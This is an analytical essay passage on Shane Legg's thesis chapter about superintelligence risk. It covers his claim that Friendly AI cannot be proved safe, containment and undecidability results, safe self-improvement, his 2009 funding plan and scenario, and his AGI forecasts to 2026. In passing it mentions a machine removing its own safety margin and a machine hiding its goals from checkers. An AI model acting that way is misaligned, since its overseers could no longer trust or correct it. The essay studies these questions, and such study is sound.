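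| Speed | An intelligence explosion soon after the first general machine; silent on how long it would take | A sudden jump is the most likely outcome, but plans must allow for slow progress |
| Probability | At least a small chance that the machines arrive; silent on the chance of disaster | No figures, but disaster is the expected result if a very powerful AI isn't Friendly |
| Remedy | Begin serious study and preparation | Solve the technical problem of Friendly AI before anyone builds general AI |
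| Audience | AI researchers who consider the subject almost taboo | People who study or fund work on global catastrophes, as well as AI researchers |
| Standard of proof | A small probability is enough to justify study; silent on how to show that a machine is safe | Strong technical assurance, if possible with mathematical proofs; testing isn't enough |

Legg doesn't dispute the claims he leaves out, including that minds can differ enormously, that a small mistake in a goal could be fatal, and that safety might need a proof. He and Yudkowsky come closest to conflict over rewards. In Chapter 4 Legg assumes that people can set a machine's main objective through its reward, while Yudkowsky gives the reward button as an example of how they might fail to give a machine the goal they intend.

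Legg claims less, so he has less to defend. If four independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Yudkowsky himself warns that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find it more convincing. But the Institute's conclusion doesn't depend on every claim being true in its strongest form. A machine that improved slowly could still have a bad goal, and a machine with fairly human motives could still be dangerous.

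The difference is partly due to their audiences. Legg had to persuade sceptical computer scientists that the subject belonged in research at all, and talk of tiny smiling faces might have put many of them off. Yudkowsky wrote his chapter for a book whose readers already took unlikely catastrophes seriously, but he worried that even the few people who worked on such dangers would give AI too little attention.

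### What Legg wrote about the Institute

Legg presents the Institute as evidence that serious people had begun to think about the issue. After calling it "perhaps the premier organisation" for the safe and beneficial development of powerful AI, he lists eight speakers from its 2007 conference:

- Rodney Brooks, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory
- Barney Pell, AI researcher and chief executive of Powerset
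- Wendell Wallach, lecturer in bioethics at Yale
- Sam Adams, engineer at IBM
- Paul Saffo, lecturer at Stanford
- Peter Norvig, director of research at Google
- Peter Thiel, founder of Clarium Capital and co-founder of PayPal
- Ray Kurzweil, futurist and inventor

Legg thinks the calibre of these speakers shows that people were starting to take the issues seriously. Their presence is good evidence that the subject had become respectable enough for them to appear in public, but speaking at a conference doesn't commit anyone to the organiser's views. Legg doesn't report what any of them said about danger.

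He then names three other notable people who had spoken or written about the dangers: Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems; Martin Rees, president of the Royal Society; and Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom wasn't completely independent of the Singularity Institute. He had spoken about existential risks at its 2006 conference, as IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) shows, and he was an editor of the book that included Yudkowsky's chapter.

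Legg says that Yudkowsky had written a number of documents, mostly about safety and ethics, and had ideas about how to develop Friendly AI, but he doesn't explain Yudkowsky's arguments. He adds that none of these writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The chapter in the Oxford book didn't change that, since a book isn't a journal. But the field was tiny. Yudkowsky says that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the global risks of AI to cite, and Legg's own closing chapter hadn't been peer-reviewed by a journal either.

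The remark about journals is useful to a sceptical reader because it shows that the leading organisation's main ideas hadn't passed peer review. It is the only reservation about the Institute in the risk section, although Legg criticised the Institute's strategy the following year.

### How independent was Legg's view?

The Institute was also interested in Legg's field. Legg reports that it included a 2007 paper by his supervisor, Hutter, in its core reading list, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Institute, was examining whether the theory of AIXI could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hopes his introduction to AIXI in Chapter 2 will encourage others to explore such research. Yudkowsky also cites a 2003 paper by Schmidhuber, Legg's co-advisor, for an idea related to his own about proofs and self-modification.

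Legg won the $10,000 prize on completing his doctorate, which suggests 2008 or soon after. Lecture List includes "Canadian" in the prize's name, which could describe the dollars or a Canadian branch of the Institute. The award came after he had written the thesis, so it can't explain his praise unless he already hoped to win it. It does show that people connected with the Institute valued his work.

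Given these links, Legg's praise shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the Institute's case. He was recommending an organisation that recommended his supervisor's theory, and both sides stood to gain if more people took superintelligence seriously. But his argument for studying the danger hardly relies on the Institute's authority. He doesn't use its claims about the variety of minds or misstated goals, and he takes the idea of an intelligence explosion directly from Good, so readers can assess his reasons for early preparation without accepting anything Yudkowsky wrote.

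## Did Legg think a machine could be proved safe?

In September 2006, while still a doctoral student, Legg argued on his blog that nobody could prove an AI to be Friendly. He was challenging the Singularity Institute, which wanted mathematical proof because it didn't trust testing. Later writers on AI safety cite the post as "Unprovability of Friendly AI". Members of an AGI mailing list also knew a page of his called "Friendly AI is bunk", which may have been the same post or a companion to it.

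The argument seems to have failed. Legg thought he had a sketch of a proof, but "in the end it wasn't solid", according to Nintil's blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*. The blogger, too, doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Chapter 5 of the thesis does contain two sound theorems that are easy to mistake for theorems about safety. The first is that powerful predictors have to be complex, and the second is that beyond some level nobody can prove how powerful they are.

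### The argument of 2006

A reader who had seen an outline of Legg's argument summarised it in May 2016, in a comment on Nintil. In his account it goes roughly like this:

1. People want an AI that is both powerful and safe.
2. A proof that a machine is both would include a proof that it is powerful.
3. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove that a sufficiently powerful machine is powerful.
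4. So nobody can prove that such a machine is both powerful and safe.

This account of the argument is second-hand, and Legg's own version may have been more careful. As summarised, the argument applies only to powerful machines. It uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem in step 3, which assumes that "this machine is powerful" is one of the true but unprovable statements.

If step 3 is true, the conclusion follows. But the commenter pointed out that designers don't need to prove the machine is powerful. They could prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe, and find out how powerful it is by using it. Similarly, an engineer can show that a dam's valve is too narrow to flood the town without knowing how clever the machine controlling it is.

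The commenter's example of such a result came from MIRI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. MIRI's researchers studied imaginary programs that can read each other's code. They assumed that one such program was extremely powerful and proved that it would cooperate with a copy of itself. Nintil's author replied that there was still a big gap between simple agents in simple games and a full AGI.

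### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

Legg's theorems are about programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, all its predictions are right. The complexity of a sequence, like that of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Theorem 5.3.3 states that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. The proof uses an infinite sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is always wrong.

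Suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Suppose also that each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess. It starts by guessing 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next digit is 1. The sequence goes 101010…, a simple alternating pattern, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

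The same trick works against any predictor. A program that prints the sequence the predictor cannot learn needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

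This limit is nearly exact, since a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print. The predictor must contain one large number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print digits forever. To predict the 501st digit, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed 501 digits, then copies the first of those h that matches the sequence so far. At first, the h programs may include some that later stop printing. Eventually they include only those that print forever, and each further mistake permanently rules out one of them.

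But nobody has a general method for finding h, and because the theorem sets no limit on running time, the predictor might take longer than the age of the universe to make a prediction.

### Why nobody can prove that they work

Theorem 5.6.1 shows that any fixed set of axioms has a complexity threshold. For every level above it, some predictors can learn all sequences up to that level, but none can be proved to do so from those axioms.

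The argument uses a hypothetical program that lists every possible proof from the axioms, one after another. When it finds a proof that some predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, it prints that predictor and stops. The program is short because it contains only the axioms, some instructions and the number n, which takes very few bits to write down, just as a million takes only seven digits.

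If the search succeeds, the short program is a complete description of the predictor it prints. But Theorem 5.3.3 rules out a short description when n is large. The search must therefore fail, so no such proof exists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reversing a predictor's guesses takes 1,000 bits of instructions. The axioms and the search instructions take 10,000 bits, and writing down n takes 2 log₂ n bits.

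| n | A predictor must be longer than | Length of the search program | Can the search succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 bits | 10,025 bits | Perhaps |
| 11,000 | 10,000 bits | 10,027 bits | Perhaps |
| 12,000 | 11,000 bits | 10,027 bits | No |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 bits | 10,040 bits | No |

Adding axioms raises the limit by only about as many bits as it takes to write them down. That is why Legg could say the problem starts at a "moderate" level of complexity.

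Both theorems come from *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a paper Legg presented at a conference in 2006, the same year as the blog post. Nintil's author says the argument in the post was independent of the theorems. But the second theorem looks a lot like step 3, with "powerful" defined as able to learn every sequence up to some complexity.

### Power and safety

In the paper's abstract, Legg says incompleteness limits the power of mathematics to analyse prediction algorithms "and indeed intelligent systems in general". Extending the limit to intelligent systems is reasonable if the aim is to prove how capable a system is, because an environment can reward an agent for guessing the next digit, and an agent that does well in every such environment has to be a good predictor.

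Mathematicians may still be able to prove other things about the system. Suppose someone puts one of Legg's unprovable predictors in a computer whose only output is a screen showing 0 or 1. Anyone can prove that the screen will never show a 2, however good the predictor is. A very complex program can also be completely predictable. For example, it might always guess 0 and contain a million random digits that it never uses.

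Legg's theorems require a predictor to learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that take an absurd amount of computation to produce. Legg thought sequences that take little computation were a better target. People can't predict the harder ones either, so a machine could be far more capable than any human without meeting the theorems' standard. Nintil's author reads the theorems as showing that any AI algorithm powerful enough to be interesting can't be proved to work. He infers that the first superintelligence will probably appear by accident, when someone is experimenting with machine learning code. That may turn out to be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

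### Checking every program and proving something about one

A different mathematical argument against proofs of safety is based on undecidability. A question about programs is undecidable if no single method answers it correctly for every program.

Suppose a checker could tell, for any program controlling the dam's valve, whether the program will ever open it. For any program X, we could write a new one that keeps the valve shut while it runs X, then opens the valve if X finishes. Applying the checker to this new program would reveal whether X ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every X, so the checker can't exist.

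This result is about all programs at once. For a particular program, the answer may be easy to prove:

| Program | Does it ever open the valve? | Is there a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends only the command "shut" | No | Yes |
| Opens the valve when it starts | Yes | Yes |
| Searches for an exception to an unproved conjecture and opens the valve if it finds one | Nobody knows | Not so far |
| Does the same search, but a second program blocks every "open" command | No | Yes |

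The last program includes the search that nobody can settle, and it is still easy to prove that the valve stays shut.

Designers can therefore use a checker that can answer "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. The checker will reject many safe programs, but the designers need only one that passes. They can also write the program and its proof together, choosing each part so that they can reason about it. Yudkowsky had made this reply, using the example of chips that multiply correctly.

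The distinction also matters for later work on controlling AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of construction, with harm to people in place of the open valve. A perfect containment program would have to decide whether any given program will cause harm, which would also solve Turing's problem. This rules out a method that correctly judges every program, but people can still refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety.

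The standard reply to undecidability doesn't settle whether people can prove any superintelligent machine safe. The blocked program in the table is safe because it can't do anything with the valve. A useful machine would have to open the valve on some days and not on others, and the proof would have to cover its reasons for each choice. If the machine learns or rewrites its own code, the proof would also have to cover what it becomes. Nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible, but it would be much harder than a proof about a multiplying chip.

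### What would the proof have to establish?

Even if the mathematics is possible, someone has to state precisely what "safe" means. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, discusses this difficulty. One example it repeats is a rule that it is no crime to painlessly kill, for some other benefit, a person who would die a microsecond later anyway. A machine could exploit this seemingly harmless rule by redefining its units of time so that a thousand years counted as an instant. Even a flawless proof that the machine obeys the rule would then protect nobody.

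The machine might instead learn what people value from their behaviour. The proof would then be about how it learns. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider this one of the most promising long-term approaches, but they warn that there may be several valid ways to work out what people would want on reflection, with no objective reason to prefer one. The machine would also have to behave safely from the start, before it had learned enough to understand its mistakes.

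Ben Goertzel, who criticised the Institute's "Scary Idea" later in 2010, preferred to aim for something easier to prove. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he asks how a machine could keep its original goals while it improves itself beyond its makers' understanding. He calls such a machine "steadfast". Proving that a machine is steadfast doesn't require defining what is good for humanity, but a steadfast machine with a bad goal is more dangerous than one that might drift away from that goal.

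Incompleteness is also a problem for steadfastness, in another form. Suppose a machine will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, implies that no consistent system of this kind can do that. This rules out the simplest way of guaranteeing safe self-improvement, but not safe self-improvement itself. The machine may still be able to prove more limited things, such as that a particular successor will never open the valve.

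A proof about a program also doesn't cover the machine running it unless the proof includes the hardware. Even if a program never sends the command "open", a short circuit could open the valve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) gave a similar example, in which an arithmetic error changes the value an AI puts on cheesecake from 10^−3 to 10^50. The commenter concluded that a robust solution to Friendliness would have to be a finished AGI with its code tied to a proof, because a theory alone couldn't exclude such errors.

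In the same discussion, Legg raised the related objection that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. This was a better objection than his 2006 argument, because the way to avoid undecidability is to prove something about one particular program, and in 2008 nobody had a program for a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky answered that problems of Friendly AI *are* problems of AGI, only with many of the possible designs already excluded as unstable. If so, designers need some theory first to know which designs to avoid, but they would still need an actual design before they could finish the proof.

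### Is a proof necessary?

People trust many machines without proofs. The commenter who summarised Legg's argument on Nintil was confident that his laptop wouldn't catch fire while he typed, and thought similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. The blog's author compared this to a bridge, which engineers design to carry perhaps 1.5 times the expected load. He doubted that a safety margin would work as well for a superintelligence, because the machine could understand that the margin was part of itself and decide to remove it. He later added in a note that he had become more optimistic about Friendly AI.

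The case for proof is strongest if the machine will rewrite itself many times. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the machine's goals. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is then about 37%. A proof that covers every rewrite would avoid this accumulating risk. But the machine might get better at checking its own work. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with each rewrite, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however many rewrites there are. Very high reliability might therefore be enough without a proof, as long as it improves quickly.

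Legg neither repeats nor withdraws the unprovability claim in the closing chapter, and nothing in the risk section depends on whether a proof is possible. He may have left it out because the argument had failed, or because it would have distracted from his advice to start studying the danger. The claim is compatible with that advice, since people have more reason to look for other kinds of protection if they can't prove a machine safe.

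A few months after defending the thesis, Legg treated safety as a matter of degree. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he should have told himself years earlier, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Legg replied in the comments that if somebody was going to turn on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers hadn't considered safety at all. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

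Another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* thought this was compatible with asking for proof. If designers know that their plan has at least a 1% chance of success, he wrote, they already have a Friendly AI design, though maybe not a very good one. It is "provably" safe with a probability of 1%, and they should use it if disaster is otherwise 99.9% certain. This is a much weaker demand than a guarantee, but it still requires designers to know the odds, and a team that has merely been careful may have no idea whether its machine has a 1% or a 50% chance of being safe.

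## What did Legg say in 2009 about who should build such a machine, and when?

In the closing chapter, Legg asks people to prepare for superintelligent machines but doesn't say who should build one or give a date. He addressed both questions in 2009, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in London. In August he wrote a blog post, "Funding safe AGI", about how to organise the work. On 31 October he gave a public talk that ended with a frightening scenario for the early 2020s, and in December he published a forecast with probabilities.

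### One horse or several

In "Funding safe AGI" Legg criticises the Singularity Institute, which he had praised in the thesis a year earlier. His impression "from the outside" is that the Institute thinks building AGI is so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, has any hope of being safe. He argues that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" will almost certainly fail.

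He would prefer a parent organisation that works like a venture capital firm:

1. It backs several promising teams.
2. It drops teams that make no progress and picks up new ones with new ideas.
3. In the background, people develop general ideas about safety.
4. Once a team makes serious progress, the focus shifts to making that team's design as safe as possible.

This fits the thesis well. Legg wrote in it that nobody could predict which technique would suddenly advance, so an organisation that backs only one will probably back the wrong one. He also argued in 2006 that nobody could prove an AI to be Friendly, which would make a project that insists on proof look hopeless.

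Legg's reading of the Institute was roughly fair. Yudkowsky wanted people to solve the problem of a machine's goals before building it, with proofs if possible. But he was less attached to having the Institute do everything itself, at least later. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says it doesn't necessarily have to be "in MIRI's basement", apparently meaning the work of building a safe AI.

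Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 20 teams have an equal chance of building the first AGI, and the chance of disaster is 20% if the winner gets no help with safety. Help from a parent organisation would cut that to 10%, and a proof would cut it to zero.

| Strategy | Chance of backing the winner | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Back nobody | 0% | 20% |
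| Back one team that has a perfect proof | 5% | 19% |
| Back ten teams and help them with safety | 50% | 15% |
| Back ten teams, but the money starts a race that makes every team's risk half as large again | 50% | 22.5% |

The team with the proof hardly reduces the danger because it usually loses. It would need a 25% chance of finishing first to do as well as the ten teams, and having to prove everything would probably slow it down.

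The bottom row shows the obvious objection to Legg's plan, which is that most of the money given to AGI teams pays for making machines more capable. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* describes a scenario in which a $15 million investment in the AI start-up Vicarious sets off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that paid for basic research on capabilities, it would buy about 1,500 person-years of work, and any team with apparent progress could easily get a few hundred more. The paper describes this as one of the worst possible cases, because the teams would have no strong incentive to be safe.

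Legg's parent organisation could make safety a condition of funding, which is a real difference. But other investors most want to fund a team that has just made serious progress, so the parent might lose its influence when the plan depends on it. Dropping teams that don't make progress also rewards speed, and a team that paused to work on safety could look much like one that was failing.

The other objection is that the plan leaves most of the safety work until late. In the same 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" on the verge of disaster and handing it results that would make its AI safe. Legg's parent organisation would be in a better position, since it would know the team and its design from the beginning, but it would still have a problem if the design could not be fixed without starting again.

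Legg's warning in the thesis against waiting too long also applies here. The general work in the background is meant to address it, but whether it does depends on how much money and talent that work gets.

There is also a decent argument for doing safety work later. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), an American charity evaluator, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky says that people working with computers will probably surpass unaided people in every field, including the study of intelligence itself, before computers do so alone. Researchers might therefore get new tools before AGI arrives that make earlier safety work pointless. This supports Legg's view only if there is enough time to use the tools before AGI arrives, and a fast intelligence explosion might not leave much.

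Goertzel, like Legg, was a friend of the Institute who rejected its approach. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he mentions that he was one of its advisors. He wrote the essay after people influenced by the Institute attacked a post about his own AI project.

The type of organisation that builds AGI may matter as much as the number of teams. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, researchers asked people at a 2009 AGI conference how likely harm would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a for-profit company. Legg's comparison with venture capital suggests a company would build it. Hibbard had warned about AIs that companies build for profit, and a parent organisation with its own investors might have the same motive.

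### The Halloween Scenario

Legg gave his October talk to about 50 people at a meeting of the British transhumanist group UKH+ at Birkbeck College. In his abstract, he promised to finish with the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?", which is almost the title of the risk section.

The chairman of the meeting, Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of the 43 slides. On it Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

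- Desktop computers that can do 10^15 operations a second (a petaflop) will be widely available.
- AI researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a kind of neural network in which each layer learns patterns in the layer below.
- Scientists will understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

He concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results and then be allowed to use the supercomputers of the time, which would do 10^18 operations a second (an exaflop). But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

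Wood explains that the combination is frightening because someone could take an algorithm that is almost at human level on a desktop and run it on a machine a thousand times as powerful, and superintelligence might suddenly appear. Legg gave no reason in the thesis why a much larger machine would follow the first demonstration, but in the talk that machine already exists and the researchers only need permission to use it. This is a better argument for a sudden jump in computing power, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent the algorithm would become.

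Legg spent most of the talk defending his assumptions. One of his examples was MC-AIXI, a scaled-down AIXI that real computers could run. It had learned tic-tac-toe, paper-scissors-rock, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in good strategies. Its makers were teaching it checkers and planned to move on to chess. MC-AIXI was progress towards a general learner, but it was still very far from human level.

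On the brain, Legg described genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the reward system on and off. He had asked several researchers whether they would understand the system before 2020, and they typically said yes, well before then.

Here is how the scenario compares with what happened:

| Legg's expectation | The early 2020s |
|---|---|
| Widely available petaflop desktops | Probably too optimistic. A desktop would have needed about ten of Nvidia's V100 chips |
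| Algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks | Neural networks with many layers became very powerful, but developers mostly used other designs and understood them poorly |
| A fairly good understanding of reward in the brain | Hard to score, because "fairly well" could mean many things. The leading AI systems didn't depend on it |
| Many groups working on brain-like AGI | Many groups pursued AGI, but their networks resembled the brain only loosely |
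| Exaflop supercomputers | Correct. Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022 |
| No practical theory of Friendly AI | Correct |

Nobody created a superintelligence by moving a nearly human-level algorithm from a desktop to a supercomputer. One reason is that developers found their best algorithms by using more and more computing power, so they had no finished algorithm to move to a bigger machine. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes five years. People therefore had some time to study each generation of systems before the next.

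The part about safety is more worrying because Legg was right. In the thesis he had argued that the machines might arrive and that preparing for them would take a long time. In the talk he said he expected them to arrive before safety was worked out. Wood says Legg based this partly on the views of people working on Friendly AI, who also didn't expect significant progress by then.

Wood considers two responses. One is to try to move research from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thinks would be very hard because research goes on independently in many countries. The other is to look for reasons to believe that AGI will take longer, which he calls "reckless". Legg's own funding plan is a third response, but independent research is a problem for it too, since a parent organisation has no control over teams it doesn't fund.

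One commenter on Wood's report thought that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which might be too late, unless they could somehow constrain an AGI to the goal of creating Friendly AI. Another doubted the danger, reasoning that intelligent people are usually good and that a superintelligent machine would see us as its "stupid parents" and not want to kill us. That assumes the machine would have something like human family feeling, which Yudkowsky had argued designers can't take for granted.

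### A most likely year and an average year

For ten years Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He made this more precise in his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (7 December 2009). The most likely year was still about 2025, the mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to the period from 2018 to 2036.

The mean is later than the mode because AGI could be much later than expected but not much earlier. Suppose there are five equally likely outcomes: 2023, 2025, 2025, 2029 and 2038. The most common year is 2025, but the average is 2028 because 2038 raises it. Legg explains in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had worked out his beliefs more systematically and found that the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the average. He says he hadn't become more pessimistic.

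Neither number says when there is an even chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is the median, and it takes a little more work to find. In 2011 Legg described his distribution as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the waiting time starts at the beginning of 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. For a bell curve with centre μ and width σ,

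mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15 and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is then about 17 years, which falls at the end of 2026. The shortest range that contains 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, close to the range Legg gave.

If this reconstruction is right, Legg's 2009 forecast put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at about 50%. The forecast would be seriously in doubt only if AGI still hadn't arrived in the late 2030s, though a reader who remembers only "2025" might think it has already been proved wrong.

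Legg's first reason for the forecast was computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and thought 10^20 was likely before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Supercomputers reached 10^18 two years later than he expected. No machine in the official ranking looks set to reach 10^20 before 2030, since the fastest one in June 2026 would have to be 45 times faster, although the largest AI data centres may already exceed that speed in less precise calculations.

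Legg thought the brain's system for learning from rewards already looked like a sensible design for an AGI. The cortex was harder, and he doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would help AGI researchers much for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to do the cortex's job. This was quite a good guess, since by 2019 neural networks could write fluent text, though they were still far from doing everything a cortex does.

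When a reader asked how neuroscience could help, Legg replied that each hint from the brain narrows the search for a working design, and that the number of possible designs shrinks exponentially as hints accumulate. If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand. This works only if the hints are correct and each one adds something new. Even then, a thousandth of an enormous number of designs may be too many to search.

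### Was he too confident?

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected to the 90%. He argued that other people with similar ability and knowledge would give very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together. The few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

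Shulman then pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He evidently wanted AGI to take longer than he predicted, even though he would co-found an AGI company the following year. He then dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as "shaky and speculative", but conceded that he hadn't had much exposure to it.

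Shulman seems to have been right that the range was too narrow. Legg's arguments are reasons to expect AGI fairly soon, but they can't rule out an unknown difficulty that takes decades to solve. In a 2011 interview, Legg allowed more room for late dates, putting a 90% chance on AGI by 2050.

### The forecast in late 2026

Legg has repeated the forecast for years, usually as an even chance of AGI by 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years*, a report on a 2023 interview, traces it to his blog in 2011, but he had already given the main numbers in 2009. Legg said in the interview that no single test could show that a machine had general intelligence, and that the machine would have to do many different things with no gaps in its abilities.

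Legg has since defined the target more clearly, and it may now be easier to reach. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The "roughly human level AGI" of 2009 could mean either. If it meant full AGI, his date has moved to the early 2030s, later than his original average but within his original range.

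In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The headline's warning resembles the worry he expressed on Halloween 2009. Two months later, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65% after a run of AI-assisted scientific results. The most famous was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A mathematician at MIT had finished a series of technical checks on the proof by 27 November, but the institute that offers a $1 million prize for one hadn't yet accepted it. But people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

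Legg was in effect becoming more optimistic when he repeated the same 50% for years, because each year without AGI leaves less time before 2028 and should lower the probability unless there is good news. On the reconstructed distribution from 2009, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives in the next two years is about 25%. His figure of 65% is far higher, so it must rest mostly on recent progress rather than the reasons he gave in 2009.

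Legg's DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has moved towards the same date. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and in April 2026 he said AI systems still couldn't learn continuously from experience and made basic mistakes in logic. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. The two men's forecasts aren't independent, since they founded the same company, but Hassabis had been giving later dates than Legg until then.

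Legg also predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. By September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he personally thought so too, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Neither gave a definition or a test. In November Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there still weren't any cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Legg himself had said in September that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI.

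## How has the chapter been read since, and did Legg keep to it?

In a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute cited Legg's thesis to support the claim that machine intelligence is possible. They did not cite it on danger, even though its risk section praises their organisation. This was sensible, because the Institute already had more detailed arguments about danger than Legg's, and his pages on whether such machines are possible offered arguments that sceptics would have to answer.

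Some later readers have read far more about danger into the chapter than Legg wrote. Legg has kept to its main advice, to prepare early. But he has since given rough odds of human extinction, and he now supports regulation, which he didn't mention in the chapter.

### A quotation from the wrong place

*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for newcomers, starts by asking whether anyone in the real world thinks about superintelligence, and gives Legg as one example. According to the FAQ, he described superintelligent AI in interviews as "the number one risk for this century" and as "something approaching absolute power".

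The phrase about absolute power comes from the last paragraph of the thesis, not from an interview. Legg writes that if anything is ever to approach absolute power, a superintelligent machine "would come close". He isn't predicting disaster, and two sentences later he ends the thesis with the hope that careful preparation might bring "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before".

The other phrase does come from a 2011 interview with Legg, but the wording is slightly different. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen "a close second", though he admitted that he knew little about pathogens.

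Side by side, the two phrases read like a single statement that absolute power is the reason for the danger. But Legg wrote them three years apart, and in the thesis power can serve good or bad ends. The mistakes barely weaken the FAQ's point, which is only that serious people were worried. Legg had made a similar argument in the risk section by listing well-known conference speakers, and by 2016 such lists included him.

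### Paperclips and shutdown

An online summary of Legg's thesis goes much further, describing the final third as being about how to make a superintelligent machine do what people want. Its author also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the thesis on a short reading list for people serious about AGI, so newcomers may well look for a summary like this one.

The final third of the main text is about 50 pages long, but the risk section takes up only about two pages. On page 131, Legg is still testing a learning algorithm on a task where an agent has to cross a windy grid. The table compares some of the summary's other claims with the closing chapter.

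| Claim in the summary | What the closing chapter contains |
|---|---|
| There are four routes to superintelligence: more speed, self-improvement, evolution and brain emulation | Three routes: scaling down AIXI, brain simulation and evolution. Speed comes up as a reason to think brains aren't the best possible intelligence |
| Self-improvement is the most important route | No ranking of routes. Legg quotes Good on what would happen after the first general machine |
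| Human-level AI might become superintelligent within days or hours | A much larger machine would follow "shortly thereafter". Legg gives no figure |
| A machine told to maximise paperclips may do something nobody intended | No such example |
| A machine may hide its real goals from the people checking it | Nothing |
| A machine that rewrites itself may lose its original goals | Nothing |
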